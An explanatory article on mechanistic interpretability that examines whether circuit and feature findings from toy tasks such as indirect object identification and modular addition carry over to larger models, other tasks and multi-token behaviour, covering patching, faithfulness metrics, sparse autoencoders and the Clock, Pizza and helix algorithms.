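# Do interpretability findings on simple tasks carry over to complex, multi-token behaviour?

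## Circuits, features and the simple tasks used to study them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying the computations inside them. Most recent work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn to continue text by training on very large collections of text. Training adjusts a model's millions or billions of numerical weights until its predictions are good. Nobody writes the procedure that those weights implement, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

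A language model does many things at once, so researchers usually start with a toy task, which is a short, templated task with a known right answer, most often a single word or number. They then look for the parts of the network that produce that answer. Toy tasks matter mainly as a step towards understanding a target behaviour, such as writing a working program or refusing one request and granting another. It is far from obvious that explaining the toy task helps much in explaining the target behaviour.

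### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer processes them. An embedding turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers modifies the vector, and an unembedding converts the final version into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to be the next token.

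Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. This running total, called the residual stream, does no processing of its own and carries information from earlier layers to later ones. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from the residual stream at earlier tokens to the residual stream at the current one. An MLP layer passes the vector at each token position separately through a large set of neurons. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of the literature, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

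A forward pass, which is one run through the model's layers, produces scores for the next token. To write a paragraph, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds of times. A study of a toy task typically examines only the prediction at the last position of a single pass.

### Tasks, patching and circuits

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a task by its inputs, the expected outputs and a continuous metric of performance. In the standard example, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token ("Mary") minus the logit of a chosen wrong one ("John").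 In practice, researchers generate a dataset of such sentences from templates and average the metric over it.

Activation patching is appealing because it tests whether part of a model causally affects its answer, not only whether the two are correlated. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an attention head helps the model answer "Mary". She first runs the model on a nearly identical sentence in which Mary does the giving, so the right answer is "John", and stores the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes. She then runs the original sentence, replacing that head's output with the stored value. If the logit difference drops, the head carried information that distinguishes the two sentences.

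The choice of twin, or counterfactual input, determines what patching can reveal. Both sentences are in English and both call for a name at the end, so patching cannot detect the machinery that handles those shared features, because it behaves the same in both runs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Replacing a name with a random one tests how the model chooses the right name over a random name, which is a different problem from producing the right name in the first place.

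Ablation is the removal of a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never receive in normal use. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it and preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Their reference set used the same templates filled with three unrelated names. Averaging over these prompts removes information about which name occurs twice but preserves the information that a name should come next. Patching in activations from a closely matched prompt also counts as ablation when the aim is to remove the component's contribution.

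Researchers use these tools to look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they think carries out a given behaviour. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are typically heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the routes between them. They then score nodes or edges by the effect of patching them and keep the important ones. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, which together detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other. Tigges and colleagues automate the search and take the smallest circuit that retains at least 80% of the full model's performance.

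### Faithfulness

The test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see how much performance is left. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, express this as a ratio, which Mueller and colleagues also adopt:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated, and m is the metric, usually the average logit difference. A circuit scores 0 if it matches the empty circuit on this metric and 1 if it matches the full model.

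For example, a full model might have an average logit difference of 4, and its circuit alone might reach 3. If the ablation patches in twin sentences, overwriting every component makes the model give the twin's answer, so the empty circuit scores −4. Then f = (3 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 7/8 = 0.875. With mean ablation, the empty circuit would probably favour neither name and score about 0, so a circuit that still reached 3 would get 3/4 = 0.75. Wang and colleagues subtract no baseline. Their full model has a logit difference of 3.56 and their circuit falls short by 0.46, which gives their figure of 87%.

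A circuit's faithfulness score applies only to the dataset used to measure it, because the metric averages over particular prompts and takes its replacement activations from particular prompts. A score of 0.875 on fifteen sentence templates doesn't show how the circuit would score on a sixteenth. The average can mislead even within one dataset. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit of Wang and colleagues and found that its score depends on the order in which the two names appear. The score also varies widely between single prompts, with some far above 100% and others below zero, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They also found that the score depends on the type of ablation, and they hold that the right type depends on what the circuit is meant to include. Zero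 ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, while mean ablation suits one who takes that mechanism as given.

So a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated. Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.20 for a circuit on one kind of garden-path sentence (a sentence whose opening invites a wrong reading) and 3.48 on another, where the isolated circuit produces a larger effect than the whole model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines faithfulness as the KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the best score is 0.

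A faithful circuit may also be incomplete. If a model contains two copies of the same mechanism, a circuit with only one of them passes the faithfulness test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) checks for this by ablating the circuit itself and seeing whether performance falls to the level of the empty circuit. Wang and colleagues use a harder test, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave similarly when the same parts are removed from both. A targeted search found removals after which the two differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original logit difference. So by their own criteria, the best-known circuit in the field leaves out part of what the model does on this task.

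### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A circuit made of heads and layers shows where a computation happens, but not what the activations represent. To find that out, researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that represent something a person can name, such as a plural subject. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but they often respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of one neuron that reacts to both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by assigning them slightly overlapping directions, which works as long as few features are active at the same time. The definition of a feature is still unsettled. Bereska and Gavves define it as a unit that cannot be split into simpler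 independent factors, and allow for features that no human would recognise.

A linear probe tests for a property that the researcher already has in mind. The researcher collects activations h for inputs with known labels and fits a simple classifier, ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned weights and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy means that the property is decodable from the activations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that the model may not depend on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that this gap arises because the probe is trained after the model, and nothing ties what the probe extracts to what the model does with it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would therefore use probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions such as patching then have to confirm.

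A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train, without labels, to represent a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. An encoder converts an activation a into a long list of numbers, z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), where σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the list, â = W_dec z + b_dec. The training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many entries. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers name a latent after the text on which it is active. They hope that latents match the model's own features, but the training doesn't guarantee this. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and the SAEs still failed to reconstruct between 1 and 15% of the variance. They then built circuits with latents as nodes. For subject–verb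 agreement in a 70-million-parameter model, fewer than 100 nodes (some of them standing for the reconstruction error) explained most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half.

### Three standard toy tasks

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task with Mary and John. Wang and colleagues chose it because it is linguistically meaningful and can be solved by an algorithm a person can state: output the name that is not the subject of the last clause. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the other in 99.3% of cases but gives it an average probability of only 49%. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to words other than the two names, which the logit difference does not include. The task is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the practical reasons: the one-token answer is easy to score, the templates vary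 along controlled dimensions, and there are earlier findings to compare against.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a prime. The prompt has the form "a b =", so with the prime 113, "100 50 =" should give 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer only on this task, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They wanted to study grokking, in which a network abruptly starts giving correct answers on unseen pairs long after it has memorised its training data. They worked out the network's full algorithm, which adds angles on a circle. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats modular addition as solved and extends the analysis to modular multiplication.

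First-letter identification is a very simple spelling task. After a few worked examples, the prompt ends with "dog has the first letter:" and the model should answer "D". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) used the task to examine SAEs. It suits this purpose because the correct label for every word is known, so if a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" is inactive on "short", it has missed a case.

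### Four senses of transfer

A finding transfers when it holds outside the setting in which researchers made it. They use the word "transfer" for four different changes of setting and do not always distinguish between them.

The mildest change is to keep the model and task the same but alter the prompts by adding a clause, changing the word order or using unfamiliar names. Researchers can also keep the prompts and test a model that is larger, trained differently or from another developer. A list of particular attention heads cannot literally carry over to a model with different heads, but the procedure those heads carry out can. Tigges and colleagues report cases in which different heads come to perform the same steps.

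Transfer to other tasks is a more ambitious claim. It would mean, for instance, that the heads which copy names in IOI also do the copying when a model answers a multiple-choice question. A separate question is whether findings hold for longer text, since a mechanism found in a prompt of about fifteen tokens may not operate in a document of fifty thousand, and an explanation of one output token may not extend to a page of them.

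Success in one of these respects is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, the IOI circuit could reappear on the same fifteen templates in a model a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, and still fail in both models on a reworded sentence.

### What makes a behaviour complex

Target behaviours usually differ from toy tasks in several ways at once, and each difference makes some part of the method harder to apply. The most visible difference is the number of tokens. A 300-token reply takes 300 forward passes, each with its own logits, and every token the model produces becomes input to later passes. If an ablation changes the fifth token, the model generates all later tokens from different text, so there is no longer a fixed output to compare against.

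Complex behaviour also combines several tasks. Turning down a request politely involves recognising what it asks for, choosing a tone, recalling facts and writing grammatically. Most of these vary at once in ordinary text, but a toy dataset is designed to hold nearly all of them constant, which lets patching isolate whatever still varies.

Long contexts also make it harder to compare prompts position by position. Twin prompts work best when they match token by token, and averaging over prompts at a given position makes sense only if that position has the same role in each prompt. Marks and colleagues average effects at each position when their data comes from templates. For other text, they first sum the effects across positions, which removes the information about where each effect occurred.

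Finally, a task may have no single right answer, but a logit difference compares one right token with one wrong one. Tigges and colleagues cannot use it even for a simple task in which a war begins in 1732 and the model must supply the last two digits of a later year in the same century. Sixty-seven endings are correct, so they compare the summed probabilities of valid and invalid years. This requires listing every valid answer, which is impossible for a task such as summarizing a novel.

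A task can have some of these properties without the others, and can have each to a different degree. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes grade-school science questions, which draw on varied knowledge and are much closer than IOI to what people ask of a model. But the questions are multiple-choice, so the answer is still a single letter.

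## Arguments for and against expecting results to transfer

Each argument for or against expecting findings on toy tasks to hold elsewhere concerns only some of the four kinds of transfer.

### Different networks may learn the same things

The universality hypothesis is that different models learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, *A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023). The argument is that networks trained on similar text face the same prediction problem. The training procedure favours some solutions over others, and some concepts may describe the world so well that any system that learns about it ends up using them. Bereska and Gavves mention both possible causes and call such concepts natural abstractions. If these pressures are strong enough, networks will learn much the same features and circuits, and a researcher who understands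 a circuit in GPT-2 small will also have learned something about models she hasn't studied.

Bereska and Gavves also describe a weaker version, in which common principles govern how networks learn to solve a task, but the particular features and circuits vary with the architecture, training settings and random initial weights. The small networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained fit this version better, since they all used circuits from one family, but which of those circuits each network learned was arbitrary. A researcher could look for counterparts of known attention heads in a new model if the strong version held, but under the weak version she would know at most what sort of algorithm to look for and would have to locate it in each model.

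Findings may not transfer even between networks trained on the same task. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied transformers that learn a bounded Dyck language, meaning correctly nested brackets up to a maximum depth. They proved that a layer's attention pattern can be almost random in a network that still does the task. In their experiments, ordinary training reached very different solutions even when they severely constrained the architecture. They conclude that inspecting individual heads or weight matrices can mislead. This criticism applies less to patching, which is a causal test, than to reading attention patterns, but a circuit diagram from one such network would still be a poor guide to the next.

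A forum thread, *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, describes a possible counterexample among language models. GPT-Neo is the same size as GPT-2 small but reportedly does IOI by combining MLP layers. One reply was that GPT-Neo is an odd model, perhaps because its developers trained it without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. That may well be right, but if every model that solves a task differently counts as odd, the hypothesis can never be proved wrong, so its supporters need to say in advance which models it covers.

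If universality holds, models of different sizes and from different developers should use the same algorithm for the same task. Under the strong version, they should also have matching parts. The hypothesis gives no grounds for expecting the IOI circuit to explain any other task, even in GPT-2 small.

### A model may use the same parts for many tasks

One argument for transfer is that models reuse the same components across tasks. A model has a limited number of heads and neurons but has to predict every kind of text. Separate machinery for each kind would quickly use up that capacity, so training should favour general-purpose parts. If so, the heads that copy a name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task probably copy other things elsewhere, and findings from many toy tasks could add up to an explanation of complex behaviour.

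In a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), Lucius Bushnaq described a hypothetical network in which findings would transfer very well. The network draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws the animal they describe. Someone could make the network draw a unicorn by setting the numbers by hand, even if it had never been trained on one. A researcher who worked out how it uses tail length to draw giraffes would also understand how it uses tail length to draw elephants.

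Bushnaq's own point was a warning about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE trained on the second half of the network might well find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", even though the network doesn't use either category in its computation. So even when a network's parts are general, a researcher's tool can produce a description based on the categories in her dataset, which would not carry over to a new animal.

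The commenter nostalgebraist replied that language models, unlike the animal-drawing network, handle a huge number of tasks, but roughly one at a time. A model with separate coordinates for the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the position in a piece of code would need far more coordinates than it has, and most combinations of their values would never occur. Nostalgebraist concluded that the model therefore uses the same coordinates for different things in different contexts.

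This uses the reuse argument's premise against its conclusion. Limited capacity does push a model to share parts between tasks, but a shared part may do unrelated jobs. A model can have both general-purpose parts that serve related tasks and parts that unrelated tasks share by accident. Researchers have counted the heads that two circuits share, but that is only half of a test. If the reuse argument is right, tasks that need the same operation will share heads, and those heads will perform the same operation in both. If the heads overlap but do different things, that supports nostalgebraist's view.

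### A tool should first work where the answer is known

Toy tasks can also be useful even if their circuits don't transfer. Nobody knows the correct explanation of how a model writes a legal brief, so researchers can't check a proposed explanation against it. On a toy task they have something to check against, so it makes sense to try a method there before relying on it for harder cases. Confidence in the method should then transfer. Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has defended most circuit research in similar terms, as case studies that help researchers build "footholds and skills" until they can deal with superposition. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes keeping the empirical check, through proxy tasks, while giving up the ambition of complete reverse-engineering.

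The argument for transfer is stronger for failures than for successes. If a method misses a known mechanism in an easy case, the failure needs explaining, but a success may depend on what makes the case easy, such as paired prompts of equal length or a single correct token.

"Known" is also ambiguous. In modular addition, researchers know the algorithm the trained network uses. In IOI, they know that the right output is "Mary", but their account of how GPT-2 small produces it is still a hypothesis. Alexandre Variengien, who worked on the original IOI study, tested that account with causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduce in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The procedure starts with a hypothesis about what information each part of a model carries. It swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies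 that this won't affect the behaviour, then measures how much of the behaviour remains.

In one such test, Variengien kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit. The average logit difference fell to 0.83, about 22% of the original, and varied greatly from case to case. The published figure of 87% came from a more lenient test, which left every path between the circuit's heads intact. Variengien's best guess is that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a succinct description of them. So when a new method's results differ from the 26-head circuit, the method may be wrong, or it may have detected something the circuit leaves out.

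If toy tasks are good tests of interpretability methods, the methods that do best on them should also do best on harder tasks. A method that excels on IOI but does worse than a simple baseline on varied text would count against the argument, whether or not the IOI circuit itself carries over.

### Narrow data may hide what a component does

Olah defends case studies but also has a serious worry about them, which he set out in an exchange on the AI Alignment Forum. The exchange was about how far researchers should study a model relative to a particular distribution, meaning a range of inputs and how often each occurs. Olah was worried about the study of full language models on narrow distributions, an approach he associated with much of the work that built on causal scrubbing.

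Olah expects superposition to affect circuits as well as features. If he is right, most of the circuits that share a component are inactive on a narrow set of prompts, so a researcher sees the component do one job and describes it accordingly. On broader inputs the other circuits become active, and the description may prove misleading as well as incomplete. Olah worries much more about misleading explanations than incomplete ones, because he wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those anyone has studied.

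In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as inputs, and quickly found patterns. When he went back to the full range of training text, his explanation no longer held. The components he had identified were also doing other things, often as their main function. Olah calls the investigation "very casual" and still suspects that there is a good explanation of how models do arithmetic, so the episode is more an illustration than a result.

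He uses an analogy from molecular biology to show what a better explanation would look like. Suppose several proteins compete to bind to the same target. A list of which proteins block which others is short, and correct as long as the mixture stays the same. A table of how strongly each protein binds takes more work to use, but it also predicts what happens in a new mixture. A circuit found on fifteen templates may be more like the list than the table.

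Not every surprise on broader data would vindicate Olah, and he draws this distinction himself. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that seems to detect golden retrievers, then learns that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds. Her description was too specific, but she can correct it because the neuron still detects a single feature. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is a worse problem, because no small correction to the description will cover both. When a toy finding fails on new prompts, it matters whether the original description was too specific or the component has unrelated functions.

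Another participant objected that Olah's worry applies equally to induction heads, a discovery he accepts. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Researchers identified them by their behaviour on text that contains repetition, but the heads do other things on other text. The same participant granted that text with repetition is far more common than IOI sentences. Olah answered that most induction heads primarily perform induction, based on an informal look at many random passages. He argued that if a component mostly does one thing, other circuits interfere only mildly and a simple analysis is broadly right. The dispute is therefore partly a matter of measuring how much of a component's activity in ordinary text the toy task captures.

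A researcher at Redwood Research, which developed causal scrubbing, then asked Olah whether studying a real model on a narrow distribution was any better than training a small model on that distribution alone. Olah said he might prefer the small model. Its training data contains nothing beyond the task, so no unseen inputs can activate hidden circuits, and a researcher's account of the model is more likely to be true. The small model may not resemble a large one, but that limitation is easy to see.

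The Redwood researcher had doubts about IOI in particular. After skimming somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages often used to train and study language models, the researcher judged that the exact IOI task is far from central to what a model has to predict. Training rewards a model for predicting its training text, so it gives little direct reward for doing IOI well.

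Yet GPT-2 small almost always gives a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one. The abilities involved, such as detecting a repeated name or copying an earlier one, probably developed because they help with much more common text. That supports the reuse argument for individual heads. It gives less support for the circuit as a whole, which may be a combination of heads specific to these templates.

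If these objections are right, a circuit will become less faithful as its prompts become more varied, and many of its heads will mostly do something else in ordinary text. The functions of single heads will also transfer better than whole circuits. If a circuit found on a few templates stayed as faithful on freely worded sentences, Olah's worry would be much weaker for that task.

### Researchers may choose tasks because they are easy to analyse

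Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because its algorithm is easy to state. That is sensible in a first study, but it favours tasks on which interpretability is likely to succeed. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" in interpretability research. Many papers present individual successes, often in toy models, and some methods work well on only a fraction of examples, so judging a method by its best cases overstates its value.

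Räuker and colleagues add that cherry-picking can influence which methods researchers develop. Some computations in a network are probably easier for people to understand than others. If researchers keep testing their methods on the easy ones, they may develop methods that cannot explain complex processes without noticing the problem. For instance, a method that assigns each feature to a single neuron will seem to work when tested on features that have their own neuron, but it will miss any feature spread across several.

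The survey's example of a technique that did not scale is the capsule network, a type of image classifier with some built-in interpretability. Capsule networks performed impressively on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but at the time of the survey they had not become competitive beyond CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The comparison with circuits is loose, since the classifier's performance failed to scale, not an explanation of it. Still, the MNIST results had given little indication that capsule networks would struggle on harder datasets.

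They propose testing methods on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and reporting where the methods fail. This is hard to do for language models because there is no list of everything a model does from which to draw random tasks. One workable substitute might be to draw random passages and use the method to explain the model's next-token prediction in each.

Selection of this kind biases estimates of how often a method works, but it doesn't make the IOI circuit wrong. Rohin Shah, commenting on work by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, argued that circuit finding still works in large models when the aim is to explain part of their behaviour, though he conceded that even then sparse circuits don't recover 99% of performance. Someone still has to choose which part to explain, and if Räuker and colleagues are right, success rates should drop when the person choosing has no stake in the method.

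In a more recent survey, *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about research on reasoning. They review work on questions that require a model to combine facts. To say where the author of *Emma* was born, for example, a model has to identify Jane Austen and then recall her birthplace. Several studies found that this ability emerges through grokking, but most of the evidence comes from small models trained from scratch on synthetic facts. Pan and colleagues consider it an open question whether the same process occurs in models trained on natural text.

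Their survey also gives a specific reason for doubt. In the synthetic experiments, the speed of grokking depends heavily on the ratio of combined facts to basic ones in the training data, and another study found that natural text often has too few combined facts to trigger it. However, there is some contrary evidence from a study of large-scale training, in which different domains went through the transition at different times. So grokking may occur in large models, but without the single sudden jump that makes it easy to study in small ones.

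Natural data also contains shortcuts that a synthetic dataset can exclude. A model may associate *Emma* directly with a village in Hampshire without representing Austen. In one study that Pan and colleagues describe, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed such shortcuts. A circuit found on clean synthetic questions could therefore be present in a deployed model but account for only a minority of its correct answers. Researchers could test this by ablating the circuit on naturally occurring questions and counting how many answers change.

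## Small networks trained on one task, compared with language models

Olah prefers studying small networks to studying narrow slices of large ones, which suggests a two-stage plan. A researcher trains a small network on a single task and works out its whole algorithm, then looks for the same algorithm in a language model pretrained on general text. Researchers have taken this plan furthest in arithmetic.

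The first stage can be unusually thorough because modular addition has so few possible inputs that a researcher can run the network on all of them. The second stage shows how much that work helps in understanding other models. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if the universality hypothesis is false, the field should shift towards automated tools that work on large models directly.

### The Clock algorithm

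*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "Clock algorithm" for the angle-adding method that Nanda and colleagues had found.

For example, the 12 numbers on a clock face sit 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. Adding the angles therefore gives 10 + 5 = 3 (mod 12) without a separate step for taking the remainder.

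A network works with vectors, so it has to do this with coordinates. For a modulus p, the embedding places each number a at the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go round the circle in order, and with k = 5 each number sits five places on from the one before. The network then combines the coordinates of a and b according to two identities from trigonometry:

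cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

In the clock example, 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5). The first identity gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the result is the point (0, 1), which is at 90°.

The last step turns this point into a logit for every possible answer c. The network multiplies the coordinates of the point by the matching coordinates of c and adds the results:

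cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero, so the logit peaks at c = a + b, plus or minus a multiple of p. On the clock face, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

A larger modulus puts the numbers closer together on the circle. With p = 59 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a little noise could change the result. Networks deal with this by adding the logits from several frequencies. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, for example, the right answer scores a total of 3 and the next number up scores only 0.69, because numbers that are close on one circle are far apart on another.

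The Clock also appears in networks trained on modular multiplication. Earlier studies had reported that these networks use all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* traces this result to the order in which those studies arranged the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 (mod 113), and multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents. When the numbers are sorted by exponent, only four frequencies stand out, and 496 of the network's 512 neurons respond mainly to a single frequency. The mechanism appeared in about 80% of training runs with different random starting weights. The algorithm therefore carried over from modular addition to multiplication, but researchers missed it at first because they used an analysis designed for addition.

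### Other solutions to the same task

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed might have learned one of many possible solutions. Zhong's group tested this by training networks on addition modulo 59, some with normal attention and some with constant attention, which adds the two embeddings. The difference matters because the Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which normal attention can do but constant attention can't.

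Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention network used the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The coordinates of the midpoint are

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's angle is therefore half the sum of the two angles, or the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling it gives the right sum in both cases. For 10 and 5 on the clock face, the midpoint is at 225°, and twice 225° is 450°, or 90° again. This is called the Pizza algorithm because the midpoints lie inside the circle, and those with the same answer lie in two opposite slices.

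The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. Its logits are

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

and the first factor shrinks to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The right answer's logit should therefore depend on the difference between the two inputs, and in the constant-attention network it clearly did. Using one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's logits, against about 75% for the Clock formula. Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks learned several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used no circles at all.

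Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole, across 703 trained networks. The inputs to the first layer of neurons formed nearly the same disc with normal attention as with constant attention, and this is the shape the Pizza predicts. Even the Clock network that Zhong's group published had this shape. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They also tested a network that receives the two numbers side by side, and its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They count this network in the same family as the others because the disc is a flattened torus.

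*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes an even broader common description. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers. For example, one group in a Pizza network with modulus 59 responds to roughly every fourth number. Combining several groups with different spacings leaves only one candidate, much as the Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders.

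So whether these networks use the same algorithm depends on how broadly one describes it. The broader description covers more networks but gives less detail about what any one of them does with a particular pair of inputs. A researcher who then studies a language model has to decide which description to look for, and a match with the broad one is weaker evidence that the details carry over.

Chughtai and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger family of tasks, in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements. One example is the 120 ways to reorder five objects, which are combined by carrying out one reordering after another. The networks turn the elements a and b into matrices and multiply these to get the matrix for the combined element. For each candidate answer c, they multiply this matrix by the inverse of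 c's matrix and add up the diagonal entries of the product. The sum is largest when c is the right answer. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

A group has several basic sets of matrices that work, and a network can use any combination of them. One network trained on the 120 reorderings used two sets, which together explained 85% of the variation in its logits. Discarding the rest reduced the test error by 70%, so it was mostly noise. But the number of sets and the order in which networks learned them varied with the training settings and random starting weights.

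### A helix in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three pretrained models with six to eight billion parameters. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so that every answer was a single token in all three models. Llama got 98% of the sums right, and the other two got about 80%.

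GPT-J's activations for numbers repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, a pattern that circles can represent. Circles are a less obvious choice here than in modular addition, because ordinary addition does not wrap around. The periods suit decimal notation because period 10 tracks the last digit and period 2 tracks whether a number is odd or even. The researchers added a period of 100 and a straight line for overall size. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, and here four circles share one line. The activation for a number a is then a linear combination of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

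To check whether the model uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation for that number with a helix fitted to the right one, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. They compared this with patching in the full activation, and with patching in only the part that lies along the directions in which activations vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding those directions, does not assume the activations contain circles. The table gives the rise at the layer where each method worked best.

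| Task | Full activation | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix keeps 86% of the effect of the full activation, and PCA keeps 73% with the same number of dimensions. But the helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation x − a = 0. The equation result is surprising, since the answer is just a. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the model's representation of numbers may have further structure that matters for tasks other than addition. So even within one model, a description that works well for one operation is incomplete for others.

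They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. With all but 1% of the neurons ablated, the model still got 80% of the prompts right.

This is good evidence that the three models represent numbers periodically and build a similar representation of the sum. It is weaker evidence that they use the Clock, because the Clock and the Pizza start from the same circles and end with the same kind of answer. The two methods differ in how they combine the inputs, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step. They suspect that the model uses the addition identities, but say they don't know the exact mechanism. In GPT-J, the MLP layers do most of the combining, whereas attention does the multiplication in the Clock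 as Zhong's group described it. The helix for a + b had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models, which may mean that Llama combines several methods.

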